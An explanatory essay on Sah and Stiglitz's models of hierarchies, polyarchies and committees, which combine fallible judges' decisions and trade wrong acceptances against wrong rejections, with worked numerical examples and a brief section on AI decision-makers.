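# Hierarchies and Polyarchies: How Decision Structures Trade Wrong Acceptances Against Wrong Rejections

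## Projects, judges and two kinds of mistake

Hierarchies and polyarchies are two ways of combining the decisions of people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only after every judge has approved it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1984) introduced the pair in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* to compare centralized with decentralized economies. They showed that, with the same judges, a hierarchy rejects more good proposals and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

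### One proposal, two managers

A firm must decide whether to launch a new product. An engineering manager and a sales manager each look at it and say yes or no. Suppose each manager approves 80 of every 100 products that would make money, and also 30 of every 100 that would lose money. Assume for now that the two managers' mistakes are independent.

Suppose the firm requires both signatures. Of 100 good products, the engineering manager passes 80, and the sales manager passes 64 of those. The firm therefore rejects 36 products it should have launched. But it also rejects 91 of 100 bad products, because the engineering manager passes only 30 and the sales manager passes only 9 of those.

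Now suppose either signature is enough. The sales manager reviews the products that engineering rejected and approves 16 of the 20 good ones, so the firm loses only 4. But the sales manager also approves 21 of the 70 bad ones. Engineering had already approved 30 bad products, so the firm launches 51 in total.

| Rule | Good products lost, of 100 | Bad products launched, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One manager decides alone | 20 | 30 |
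| Both must approve | 36 | 9 |
| Either may go ahead | 4 | 51 |

The managers are just as careful in one row as in the next. The rules differ only in what happens when the managers disagree. They split over 32 of the good products and 42 of the bad ones. The firm rejects all of these under the two-signature rule and launches them all under the one-signature rule.

### The vocabulary

A *project* is any proposal that someone can accept or reject and that would turn out good or bad by a given standard. Sah and Stiglitz mostly had profit in mind, but Sah (1991) uses the word for ideas as well as investments in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*. A *screen* is one fallible judge of projects, such as a manager, an office, a whole firm, or a piece of software.

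A screen can approve a bad project, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a good one, which is a *false rejection*. Some authors call these commission and omission errors. A screen's *approval probability* is pG for a good project and pB for a bad one. For the managers above, pG is 0.8 and pB is 0.3, so each alone rejects a good project with probability 0.2 and accepts a bad one with probability 0.3.

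A screen is informative if pG is larger than pB. If the two were equal, the manager's decisions would be unrelated to project quality. A lenient manager has a high pG and a high pB, and a strict one has low values of both, but either may be good or poor at telling good projects from bad ones.

How much each mistake costs depends on the *portfolio*, the mix of projects on offer, which is described by the share *a* that is good, the gain *g* from a good project and the loss *l* from a bad one. False rejections should worry a venture fund, which can lose its stake only once but might earn it back fifty times over, more than they worry an airline deciding whether to approve a repair.

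In a *hierarchy*, several screens must each approve a project in turn. In a *polyarchy*, the project goes ahead as soon as any one screen approves it. A *committee* lies between the two. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, define it by a k-of-n rule, under which n screens evaluate a project and it passes if at least k of them approve. When k equals n, the committee accepts exactly the projects that a hierarchy of the same screens would accept, and when k equals 1, it accepts those that a polyarchy would.

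Structures with the same acceptance rule can require different amounts of work. If 100 good and 100 bad products reach the two managers and they sit as a committee, both review all 200, for a total of 400 reviews. In the hierarchy, the sales manager reviews only the 110 that engineering passed, for a total of 310. In the polyarchy, the sales manager reviews only the 90 that engineering refused, for a total of 290. Reviews can also take place at the same time or one after another. Sah and Stiglitz give the example of writers, who may offer a book to several publishers at once but must send an article to journals one at a time. The chance that someone accepts the work is the same either way, but the cost and the wait differ.

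These models make two assumptions. First, the screens pass on only a yes or a no, because, as Sah and Stiglitz put it, complete sharing of information is costly or impossible. Second, the screens all have the same aim. They would agree on which projects were good if they could see the outcomes, and they disagree only because each has seen part of the evidence. Voting theory, by contrast, deals with how to combine the preferences of people with different aims.

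### Labels that mislead

The original papers use the statistical names "Type I" and "Type II" error, but they don't all number the errors the same way, so readers should check which is meant. Sah and Stiglitz call the rejection of a good project Type I and the approval of a bad one Type II. Csaszar (2012) keeps their numbering in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, a study of mutual funds. Other authors reverse it. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, examined how far NASA's organization was to blame for the loss of the space shuttle, and later discussion of that case treats the wrong decision to launch as Type I and a needless halt as Type II.

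Both usages are correct. In statistics, a Type I error is the rejection of a true hypothesis, so which mistake counts as Type I depends on the starting hypothesis. It is a false rejection if that hypothesis is "this project is good" and a false acceptance if it is "this launch is unsafe". The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this ambiguity.

"Polyarchy" has an older and better-known meaning. The political scientist Robert Dahl used it for the kind of democracy that large countries actually have, in which most adults may take part and the opposition may compete openly for office. His definition does not specify how many approvals a proposal needs, so a polyarchy in his sense can be full of hierarchies in the sense used here. For example, a bill that needs the assent of two chambers and a president must pass three screens in a row. The 1984 paper does not cite Dahl, but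 its reference list includes a book by Charles Lindblom, who introduced the word to political science with Dahl in the 1950s.

"Hierarchy" is the more misleading term, because it usually suggests orders passing down from the top, as in an army. In the Sah-Stiglitz hierarchy, projects move up from the bottom. The lower bureau evaluates every project and forwards only those it approves, so the upper bureau never sees the rest. Either bureau can therefore veto a project. A chief who can launch a project over the staff's objections acts as a single screen for that project. If the staff can also launch projects without asking the chief, the decision structure is a polyarchy, even though the organization chart is a pyramid.

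Sah and Stiglitz are slightly unclear on this point. Their introduction describes a hierarchy as a system in which authority is "more concentrated" and gives the example of a single agency whose rejection of an idea is final. But an agency with one decider has one screen rather than two in series, so it belongs in the top row of the table above. It makes more false acceptances and fewer false rejections than the two-signature firm.

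Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, call it misleading at best to say that a hierarchy can do everything a polyarchy can and more. That view follows from the everyday meaning of "hierarchy", in which whoever is at the top can always choose to delegate, while independent deciders cannot so easily create a top. But a superior with the right to intervene also has a duty to intervene when things go wrong, and must keep gathering the information needed to do so. Delegation turns a hierarchy into a polyarchy only if the superior firmly commits to staying out, and such commitments are hard to keep. Sah and Stiglitz left a full analysis for another occasion.

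### Central planning, markets and perfect managers

The models came out of an argument about socialism. The well-known Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem held that a socialist economy that used prices properly would behave essentially like a competitive capitalist one. Sah and Stiglitz thought the theorem reached this conclusion by leaving out the most important differences between the two systems, above all who decides what, and on what information.

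In the textbook economy there was not much to decide. Stiglitz (1989), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, borrows a picture from the economist Joan Robinson, in which the manager of a firm simply looks up the right page in a book of blueprints. A manager of that kind has a pG of 1 and a pB of 0. Put two of them in the example and they never disagree. The products that both approve are the products that either approves, namely all the good ones and none of the bad, and the firm can adopt whichever rule it likes. Sah and Stiglitz make the same observation about economies: with faultless judges, the two structures perform identically in every respect. The architecture of a system becomes worth studying once its members make mistakes. (They must also make different mistakes. Two managers who were always wrong about the same products would never disagree either.)

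A market and a planning office differ once judges can err. If one firm turns down a profitable idea, another may take it up, whereas the idea goes unused if the only agency in charge rejects it. A worthless idea also gets more chances in a market, where it can be offered to one firm after another until one accepts it. Stiglitz says that polyarchy was meant to be "suggestive of market economies". "Suggestive" is the right word, because real markets contain large firms with many layers of approval, and planned economies had more than one office.

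Sah offers two cases of good ideas that survived rejection. When photocopying became feasible, almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see an attractive market in it, and Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 paper on option pricing, which became a foundation of modern finance, before one of them reversed its decision. If there had been only one company or one journal, both ideas might have been lost. The cases illustrate the mechanism, but they are weak evidence that polyarchy is better on the whole, because they are chosen from the successes and nobody keeps a comparable list of bad ideas that should have stayed rejected.

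### Relays in series and in parallel

Engineers had met the same problem in hardware. A relay is a switch that opens or closes a circuit when it receives an electrical signal. It can fail by staying open when it should close, or by closing when it should stay open. If two relays are wired in series, one after the other on the same line, current flows only if both close. Such a circuit rarely conducts when it should not, but often fails to conduct when it should. If they are wired in parallel, on two separate branches, current flows if either closes, so the circuit fails to conduct less often but conducts wrongly more often. Sah and Stiglitz compare these circuits to a hierarchy, which places its screens in series, and a polyarchy, which places them in parallel. A closed relay corresponds to an approval, and the flow of current to a project that goes ahead.

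Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, had proved that with enough relays, properly arranged, one can build a circuit as reliable as one likes, however unreliable the relays. Drăgoi and Beiu (2019), in *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks*, describe the method as taking a small network, replacing each relay in it with a copy of the whole network, and repeating this. If each relay closes with probability p, two in series conduct with probability p² and two in parallel with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Repeatedly nesting one pattern inside the other makes the circuit's probability of conducting rise more and more steeply around some threshold value of p. Below the threshold the finished circuit almost never conducts, and above it almost always does. If the relays close more often when they should than when they should not, and the threshold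 falls between those two probabilities, the circuit will therefore be right nearly every time.

Sah gives two reasons why an organization cannot do the same with people. Complete reliability takes an infinite number of components, "which, to an economist, implies an infinite cost". And people, unlike relays, garble what they pass on, so adding more of them can add noise. A third difficulty is that the mathematics assumes each relay fails independently, while managers who went to the same business school and read the same market report may make the same mistakes.

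### Where AI comes in

The choice between structures will also arise if AI systems come to make important decisions. A *value-loaded AI* decides by its own built-in or learned account of what is good, not by a user's instructions. A society that handed all its decisions to one such system would have a single screen, though perhaps a very discriminating one. The alternative is to leave decisions with many *principals*, meaning persons, groups or states that have the authority to decide, each possibly with an AI acting on its behalf. One principal may then attempt what another refuses, for better or worse, much as firms do in a market. Sah and Stiglitz's models don't fully fit this case, because their screens agree on what a good project is and err only about the facts. An AI or a principal may also make a *value error*, which means correctly predicting what a project would bring about but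 judging the result by a mistaken standard.

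## How approval in series and in parallel combines errors

### Two screens

Suppose each screen approves a project with probability p, independently of the others. A hierarchy of n screens accepts the project with probability p^n, since all n must approve it. A polyarchy of n screens accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, since the project fails only if all n reject it. For two screens, these formulas give p² and 1 − (1 − p)², the same as for two relays.

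If two screens each approve a project independently with probability p, a polyarchy's chance of accepting it exceeds a hierarchy's by 2p(1 − p), which is also the chance that the screens disagree. This difference is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz point out that this result holds wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

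The gap between the two structures' acceptance rates is widest at p = ½ and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, so structure matters most for projects on which managers are evenly split. For the two managers from the previous section, with a pG of 0.8 and a pB of 0.3, the gap is 0.32 for good products and 0.42 for bad ones. Adding managers widens it. A hierarchy of ten such managers would accept almost no bad products but only 11% of the good ones, while a polyarchy of ten would accept practically every good product but also 97% of the bad ones.

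These formulas apply where a project needs someone's approval to start. If projects start unless somebody stops them, the results for hierarchies and polyarchies swap. In the 1985 version of their paper on economic systems, Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy in which any unit can veto a project accepts exactly what an ordinary hierarchy accepts. Vetoes require more communication, because a unit that uses one has to tell the others, whereas a firm that turns down an idea in a market need not tell anyone.

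### Which of the two earns more

The expected value of a structure, per project on offer, is the gain from the good projects it accepts minus the loss from the bad ones:

a·g·(chance of accepting a good project) − (1 − a)·l·(chance of accepting a bad one)

Suppose half the products are good, and that a good product earns $1 million and a bad one loses $1 million. One manager, who accepts 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones, earns an average of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.25 million per product reviewed. The hierarchy accepts 64% of good products and 9% of bad ones, so it earns an average of $0.275 million. The polyarchy accepts 96% and 51%, so it earns $0.225 million.

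To find the general rule, subtract the hierarchy's value from the polyarchy's. Since the gap in acceptance is 2p(1 − p) for each kind of project, the polyarchy earns more when

a·g·pG(1 − pG) > (1 − a)·l·pB(1 − pB)

and the hierarchy earns more when the inequality runs the other way. In the example the left side is 0.08 and the right side 0.105, so the firm should insist on both signatures.

Sah and Stiglitz give a simple interpretation of this rule. Suppose both managers review every product. If both say yes, the firm should launch it, and if both say no, it should not, since otherwise their reviews would be useless. When the managers disagree, only the polyarchy launches the product, so the polyarchy is better exactly when such products are worth launching on average. With equal numbers of good and bad products, only 32 of every 74 products the managers disagree on are good, and launching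 all 74 loses money.

A better portfolio favors the polyarchy. With these managers, if a good product earns as much as a bad one loses, the two structures do equally well when about 57% of the products are good. If half the products are good, they do equally well when a good product earns about 1.31 times what a bad one loses.

Which structure is better also depends on how strict the managers are. When the two kinds of project are equally common and the stakes are equal, a polyarchy is better if pG + pB is less than 1, which means that a screen is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The example's managers are lenient, since their probabilities add up to 1.1, so they do better in a hierarchy, where someone checks their approvals. Managers with a pG of 0.6 and a pB of 0.2 are strict, and for them the polyarchy is worth 0.24 and the hierarchy only 0.16.

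In 1984 Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchy were more plausible than those that favour hierarchy. The two-type model does not support so strong a claim, because they also held that the world is full of unprofitable ideas, and for given approval probabilities a larger share of bad projects favours hierarchy. If only one project in ten is good and the stakes are equal, polyarchy outperforms hierarchy only when its screens hardly ever pass a bad project. A pG of 0.5 and a pB of 0.02 would be enough, but the managers in the example are far from meeting this condition.

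Sah and Stiglitz's case for polyarchy rested more on a second version of the model, in which projects have a whole range of values. In that version, the polyarchy's advantage over the hierarchy is the average of 2x·p(x)(1 − p(x)), where x is a project's value and p(x) is the chance that one screen approves it. A disastrous project that a screen would almost never approve adds almost nothing to this average, however large the potential loss. If the chance of approval rises in a straight line with value, and values are spread symmetrically around an average of zero, the polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy when a screen approves the average project less than half the time. A long tail of very bad projects helps the polyarchy further, because the screens tend to agree on rejecting them. Which structure does better therefore still depends on how strict the screens are, and Sah and Stiglitz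 had no data on that.

### What people choose to propose

The comparison so far uses the same portfolio of projects for both structures. But people who think up projects may respond to the chances of acceptance, and Sah and Stiglitz worked out when their response improves the portfolio.

In their model, inventors receive a fixed fee for every idea they submit and a bonus for every idea accepted, and they can produce more good ideas only by producing fewer bad ones. With the example's managers, a hierarchy is about seven times as likely to accept a good idea as a bad one (64% against 9%), while a polyarchy is not quite twice as likely (96% against 51%). Inventors who get no fee therefore have more reason to look for good ideas if they face the hierarchy.

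A polyarchy attracts the better mix only if pG + pB is below 1 and the fee exceeds pG·pB/(1 − pG − pB) times the bonus. For the strict managers above, with pG = 0.6 and pB = 0.2, the fee must exceed 60% of the bonus. The model is crude because it assumes inventors care only about acceptance and not about what the project eventually earns. But it suggests a drawback of polyarchy that the break-even rule leaves out, which is that inventors have little reason to be selective when almost any project will be accepted.

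### Three screens, and the case for a majority

With two screens, a lone manager's probability of approving a project is exactly halfway between those of the two structures, because the average of p² and 1 − (1 − p)² is p. This holds for both good and bad projects, so it also holds for expected value whatever the portfolio, and 0.25 is midway between 0.275 and 0.225. Leaving aside the cost of reviews, a firm with two managers can therefore always do at least as well by using both as by using one, so long as it picks the right rule.

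That stops being true when the firm hires a third manager and considers only the two extremes.

| Structure | Good products accepted | Bad products accepted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 80% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% | 0.275 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% | 0.225 |
| Hierarchy of three | 51.2% | 2.7% | 0.2425 |
| Polyarchy of three | 99.2% | 65.7% | 0.1675 |
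| Any two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 0.34 |

With equal stakes, a lone manager earns more than either a hierarchy or a polyarchy of three whenever between 49% and 65% of the products are good. The midpoint between the two structures' approval probabilities is p + p(1 − p)(½ − p), which is below p when p is more than a half and above it when p is less. The example's managers approve good products more than half the time and bad ones less than half the time, so a lone manager approves good products more often than the midpoint and bad ones less often.

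Three managers can outperform one if a product needs approval from any two of them. This rule raises the acceptance of good products from 80% to 89.6% and lowers that of bad products from 30% to 21.6%, so it is better than a single manager for every portfolio. If one manager wrongly approves or rejects a product, the other two can outvote that manager.

A majority does not always help in this way. Compared with one screen, a 2-of-3 rule raises the chance of acceptance if p is above a half and lowers it if p is below. Three very strict managers who each approve only 40% of good products would approve 35% by majority. They would do better to require fewer approvals or to become less strict, though the model excludes the second option because it holds their probabilities fixed.

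### How many approvals to ask for

The chance of exactly j approvals is C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The chance that a project passes under a k-of-n rule is the sum of these chances for j from k to n.

The best k follows from the same reasoning as the split decision. Once the votes are in, the firm should accept a project with j approvals if such projects are worth having on average. The condition is

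(pG/pB)^j × ((1 − pG)/(1 − pB))^(n − j) > β

where β is (1 − a)l/(a·g), the loss from accepting every bad project divided by the gain from accepting every good one. Sah and Stiglitz use β as their measure of the portfolio: it equals 1 when accepting everything would just break even, and is higher for worse portfolios. In the example, each approval multiplies the odds that a product is good by 2.67 and each rejection divides them by 3.5. A rejection weighs more because these managers seldom turn down a good product.

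For three such managers and equal stakes, the condition gives the following rules.

| Share of products that are good | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Reject everything without review |
| 5% to 33% | All three must approve (hierarchy) |
| 33% to 82% | Any two of three |
| 82% to 98% | Any one of three (polyarchy) |
| Above 98% | Accept everything without review |

The extremes suit portfolios that are mostly bad or mostly good. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a worse portfolio calls for a larger k. They also show that simple majority rule is best when the portfolio is neutral (β = 1) and each member is as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. If the portfolio is good and members lean toward rejecting good projects, fewer approvals should suffice. If the portfolio is bad and members lean toward accepting bad projects, more than a majority may be necessary.

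Koh (2002), in *Optimal Organizational Design in a Dichotomous-Choice Project Selection Model*, solved the condition for k. With the example's managers, k is roughly 0.56n + 0.45 ln β, rounded up. The portfolio affects only the second term, which does not depend on committee size. For a portfolio with 10% good products and equal stakes, that term adds about one approval. The starting odds hardly matter in a large committee because the votes provide so much evidence.

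The first term means that each extra committee member should raise k by 0.56 on average here. The figure is slightly above one half because these managers are more likely to accept a bad product than to reject a good one. If the two errors were equally likely, it would be exactly one half, and the best rule would approach a simple majority as the committee grew or its members became better judges. The errors are equally likely whenever pG and pB add up to 1, as 0.7 and 0.3 do, which agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's condition. Koh writes that both must be one half, which is too narrow and would describe people who cannot tell good projects from bad.

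A review can also be useless if too few people take part. Suppose again that only 10% of products are good and the stakes are equal. Even a product that two managers both approve is probably bad, so a firm with only two managers might as well skip the reviews and reject everything. It takes three unanimous approvals to make a launch worthwhile. If 90% of products are good, it takes two rejections to justify stopping one.

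Koh calls this the minimum size of the organization. At that size, the best structure is always a hierarchy for a poor portfolio and a polyarchy for a good one. With one or two more members, a rule between these extremes is usually best. When 10% of products are good, three or four managers should require unanimity, but five should require only four approvals. Koh concludes that hierarchy and polyarchy are best only under very stringent conditions, at least when each judge's error rates are fixed.

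An organization that cannot choose its form can still choose the number of levels or units. For the example's managers, when good and bad products are equally common, the stakes are equal and reviews are free, the best hierarchy has two levels and the best polyarchy is a single manager. If only 10% of products are good, the best hierarchy has four levels, and if 90% are good, the best polyarchy has three units. Sah and Stiglitz show that, in general, a better portfolio reduces the best number of levels in a hierarchy and increases the best number of units in a polyarchy.

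### What reviews cost

If reviews cost nothing, a committee with a well-chosen k never does worse than a hierarchy or a polyarchy of the same size, because it makes the same decisions as the hierarchy when k = n and as the polyarchy when k = 1.

Costs limit this advantage in two ways. First, each extra member adds less than the one before. In the table below, the committee always uses its best k, half the products are good, and the stakes are equal. Every member reviews every product, at a cost of 0.01 or 0.03 per review (1% or 3% of what a good product earns).

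| Members | Approvals needed | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Value before costs | Value at 0.01 per review | Value at 0.03 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 2 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 3 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 0.390 | 0.340 | 0.240 |
| 8 | 5 | 94.4% | 5.8% | 0.443 | 0.363 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 6 | 96.7% | 4.7% | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.160 |

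When each review costs 0.01, the best committee has eight members, and at 0.03 it has three. At 0.05 the firm should leave the decision to one manager. Sah and Stiglitz find more generally that when members cost more, the best committee is smaller and requires fewer approvals, but the number of approvals falls by less than the number of members.

Larger committees also leave each member with less influence. In the committee of three, one member's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree with each other, which happens for 32% of good products and 42% of bad ones. In the committee of eight, the other seven must split four to three, which happens for only about 11% of good products and 10% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this might help explain why even people in seemingly important positions so often feel powerless, since more important decisions need more people's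 approval.

Cost also favours structures that stop early. A committee of three reviews every product three times, while a hierarchy of three averages 1.9 reviews per product and a polyarchy of three averages 1.7. The savings grow with size. The example's products would average fewer than 2.3 reviews each in a polyarchy with any number of firms, because most would soon be accepted.

Delay matters as well as expense. A committee can review everything at once. A hierarchy is the slowest, because every project it accepts must wait for each level in turn. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that polyarchies may have an advantage where a large organization is desirable. But a large polyarchy of judges like the example's managers would accept nearly everything, so their conclusion applies only where each screen is very strict or almost all projects are good.

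With the example's numbers, these savings help the hierarchy very little. A hierarchy of two beats both the lone manager and the committee of three only if a review costs about 0.045. If the cost is slightly higher or lower, one of the others does better.

Even that small range disappears if the three-member committee can stop when its first two members agree, since the third vote can't change the result. The committee then averages 2.4 reviews per product and still makes the same decisions.

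In Koh's 2002 paper, the organization chooses after every review whether to accept the project, reject it, or pay for one more opinion. The main result is that the best policy has two thresholds. The organization accepts if the probability that the project is good rises above the upper threshold, rejects if it falls below the lower one, and asks for another opinion if it is in between. The thresholds move as reviews accumulate and meet at the last possible review, when the organization must decide. Statisticians use the same method to decide when to stop collecting data.

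Applied to the example, with at most three reviews per product, this gives three policies:

- If a review costs less than about 0.051, the firm should continue until two managers agree.
- If it costs between 0.051 and 0.078, the firm should drop a product whose first review is negative, but give a product whose first review is positive up to two more chances to earn a second approval.
- If it costs more than that, the first manager should decide alone.

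The middle policy combines a hierarchy with a polyarchy. The first manager has a veto, as in a hierarchy, and the other two form a polyarchy, since either can complete the approval.

### Mixed structures and the limit of perfection

Most organizations are mixtures of this kind. Sah and Stiglitz describe a market economy as roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies, because each firm has several layers of approval but a project needs approval from only one firm. If there are m firms with n layers each, a project goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p^n)^m.

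A polyarchy of two firms, each a hierarchy of two of the example's managers, accepts 87% of good products and 17% of bad ones, so it beats a lone manager on both errors. Its expected value is 0.349, whereas the same four managers would be worth 0.201 in a single hierarchy and 0.119 in a single polyarchy. The reverse arrangement, a hierarchy of two polyarchies, is worth 0.331. Sah and Stiglitz say that if costs depend only on the number of managers, it is better to split up a very long hierarchy, or a very large polyarchy, in this way. A committee of four that requires three approvals would be worth more than any of these, at 0.368, but it would need four reviews of every product.

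The mixture works because the hierarchy inside each firm filters out most bad products, and the second firm gives another chance to the many good ones the first rejects. Repeating the step steadily reduces both kinds of error. If a copy of the whole four-manager structure replaces each manager, the resulting sixteen managers accept 94% of good products and 6% of bad ones. With 64 managers the figures are 98.7% and 0.7%, and with 256 they are 99.93% and 0.01%.

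Moore and Shannon used this construction to build reliable circuits from poor relays. Sah and Stiglitz argue that the result comes mostly from the number of members rather than their arrangement. A plain committee also approaches perfection if it is large enough and the required fraction k/n lies between pB and pG. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of members who approve will settle near pG for a good project and near pB for a bad one, and so end up on the correct side of k/n. In the example, a plain committee of sixteen members that requires nine approvals accepts 99.3% of good products and 2.6% of bad ones, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the nested structure of the same size.

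Cost limits how many managers are worth adding. Going from 64 managers to 256 in the nested structure raises the value of a decision by less than 0.01. If every manager reviews every product, the extra reviews pay for themselves only if each costs less than about 1/20,000 of what a good product earns.

Engineers also need many extra parts to make errors rare. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) reports an estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build dependable machines from undependable parts. If a component takes a majority vote and errs once in 200 times, reducing the chance of error to 10⁻²⁰ takes 60,000 parts in place of one. By his figures, a machine with the complexity and speed of the brain could then run for a hundred years with about one error. Such redundancy may be practical with neurons, but it is impractical with managers.

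Shannon also describes a difficulty that the committee model leaves out. In a machine, unreliable parts also have to count the votes, so one needs a majority vote on the majority vote, and so on. In Sah and Stiglitz's models, committees count votes without error and hierarchies never lose a file on its way up. These assumptions seem harmless for three managers in a meeting room, but less obviously so for large organizations with many layers, which come closest to perfection in the models.

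It is still unclear why simple structures are so common. For any given portfolio, some complicated arrangement will usually do at least as well as a simple committee, because the committee is itself one of the possible arrangements. Sah and Stiglitz suggested that simple structures may hold up better when circumstances change, since an arrangement tuned to one portfolio can do badly with the next. They left this idea for future research to test.

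In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) develop a general method for analysing any structure between full centralization and full decentralization. They prove which arrangement of a given number of fallible people is most reliable, and apply the method to a bank.

Koh, however, has also defended the extremes, by dropping the assumption that each judge's approval probabilities are fixed. In *Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making* (Koh 1994), managers choose how strict to be, and a hierarchy again suits poor portfolios and a polyarchy good ones. In *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* (Koh 2004), the organization chooses its size, its k and its members' standard of approval together. Koh concludes that if each member costs something, only a hierarchy or a polyarchy can be best.

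It is hard to accept the argument's premise that organizations of different sizes perform equally well before costs once everyone uses the best standard. Suppose a lone manager using the best standard approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.3. Three such managers could keep that standard, decide by majority, and make fewer mistakes of both kinds, as the earlier table shows. They might do even better with a different standard, and having that option could not make their results worse.

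## How judges change their standards when they know the structure

### Choosing a cut-off

So far, each manager's approval probabilities have been the same in every structure. But a manager whose approvals are checked by a colleague can reasonably be more lenient than one whose approval is final. Sah and Stiglitz therefore also studied managers who choose their own standards.

In this version, a screen observes a project's true value plus a random error and approves the project if the sum exceeds a *cut-off*, R. A project worth x passes with probability 1 − L(R − x), where L is the cumulative distribution of the error. A higher cut-off lowers both pG and pB, so a screen can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

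The example's managers fit this description. The stakes are still $1 million either way. If the managers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $1.46 million, a manager who approves every product with an estimated value above −$0.23 million will pass 80% of good products and 30% of bad ones.

Sah and Stiglitz show that the members of a polyarchy set higher cut-offs than those of a hierarchy, partly because a smaller share of the products they review is good. In the paper's polyarchy, each product goes first to one of two firms at random and moves to the other if the first rejects it. Neither firm can tell new products from those the other has rejected. If half of all products are good and both firms use the original standard, only 41% of the products a firm reviews are good, compared with 73% of those that reach the upper bureau of a hierarchy. The lower bureau reviews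 the unfiltered pool, but the upper bureau will stop many of its false acceptances, while nobody rechecks an approval in a polyarchy.

Sah and Stiglitz see this caution in real companies, which often require an expected return above 20% even though their projects earn considerably less on average.

For the example's managers, with half the products good, the cut-offs would be as follows.

| Structure | Cut-off ($ million) | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Expected value |
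|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.253 |
| Hierarchy of two | −0.76 | 78% | 19% | 0.297 |
| Polyarchy of two, each firm maximizing its own profit | 0.34 | 89% | 33% | 0.283 |
| Polyarchy of two, maximizing joint profit | 0.76 | 81% | 22% | 0.297 |

In the hierarchy, managers approve even products that look moderately unprofitable, because a colleague must also approve each one. Using the best cut-offs removes most of the difference between the hierarchy's and the polyarchy's acceptance rates.

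### Why independent firms are still too lenient

Two independent firms would choose a cut-off of 0.34, although both would earn more at 0.76. Sah and Stiglitz call the cause a *selection externality*. An externality is an effect on others that a decision-maker ignores.

Suppose one firm is considering a borderline product. Its approval changes the two firms' combined profit only if the other firm would reject the product. If the other firm would have launched it anyway, approval just moves the profit from one firm to the other. But the first firm counts that profit as a gain, and the products its rival would approve are mostly good, so approval looks more attractive than it should.

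When a firm sets its cut-off, it weights a project's value by the chance that the project reaches it. If the rival approves the project with probability p(x), this chance is 1 − p(x)/2. To maximize joint profit, the firm should instead use 1 − p(x), the chance that the rival would reject the project.

Stricter cut-offs would help both firms. When one firm rejects more projects, the other receives more to review, and Sah and Stiglitz's equations imply that it would profit on average from the extra projects it approved. Their description of the externality, that the more projects one firm rejects, the poorer the mix the other reviews, makes it sound as if firms reject too much because it leaves out that the second firm doesn't launch everything it receives.

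A corporation could avoid the problem by setting the cut-offs of both its divisions. Firms could also label the projects they reject, so that the next firm could apply a stricter standard to them, though labelling costs something. Labels would be useless in a hierarchy, where nobody looks at a rejected project again.

The same externality affects how much firms spend on accuracy. A firm that improves its screening gains partly by launching good projects that its rival would otherwise have launched, so it overestimates the return on that spending. Sah and Stiglitz could not say in general which structure's screens would be more accurate, because stricter cut-offs also change the value of additional information.

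### A reversal that depends on the shape of the errors

When approval probabilities are fixed, a better portfolio of projects favours the polyarchy. But in an example where Sah and Stiglitz let judges choose their cut-offs, the polyarchy earns more if fewer than half the projects are good, and the hierarchy earns more if over half are.

In their example, all errors within some limit are equally likely. Suppose the limit is $2 million in either direction. A product that will earn $1 million then looks worth anything from −$1 million to $3 million, and one that will lose $1 million looks worth anything from −$3 million to $1 million. A cut-off of $1 million stops every bad product but also half the good ones, while a cut-off of −$1 million passes every good product but also half the bad ones.

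| Share of products that are good | Polyarchy accepts | Hierarchy accepts | Polyarchy's value | Hierarchy's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% of good, no bad | 50% of good, no bad | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 75% of good, no bad | all good, 25% of bad | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 70% | all good, 75% of bad | all good, 25% of bad | 0.475 | 0.625 |

When most products are bad, strict cut-offs eliminate false acceptances, and a polyarchy reduces the remaining false rejections by giving each product a second chance. At 20%, the hierarchy does best when one bureau applies the strict standard and the other passes everything, an arrangement missing from the 1984 version of the paper. When most products are good, lenient cut-offs eliminate false rejections, and the hierarchy's second check reduces the remaining false acceptances.

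Sah and Stiglitz took their example to suggest that polyarchy is better if unprofitable ideas typically outnumber profitable ones. But that result depends on there being a cut-off that no bad project can pass, and no such cut-off exists when errors follow a bell curve. In the bell-curve example, if only 30% of products are good, managers would earn 0.129 per product in the best hierarchy and 0.120 in the best polyarchy, even if the polyarchy's firms coordinated their cut-offs. This agrees with Koh's 1994 finding that hierarchies suit poor portfolios even when managers choose how strict to be.

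### The unilateralist's curse

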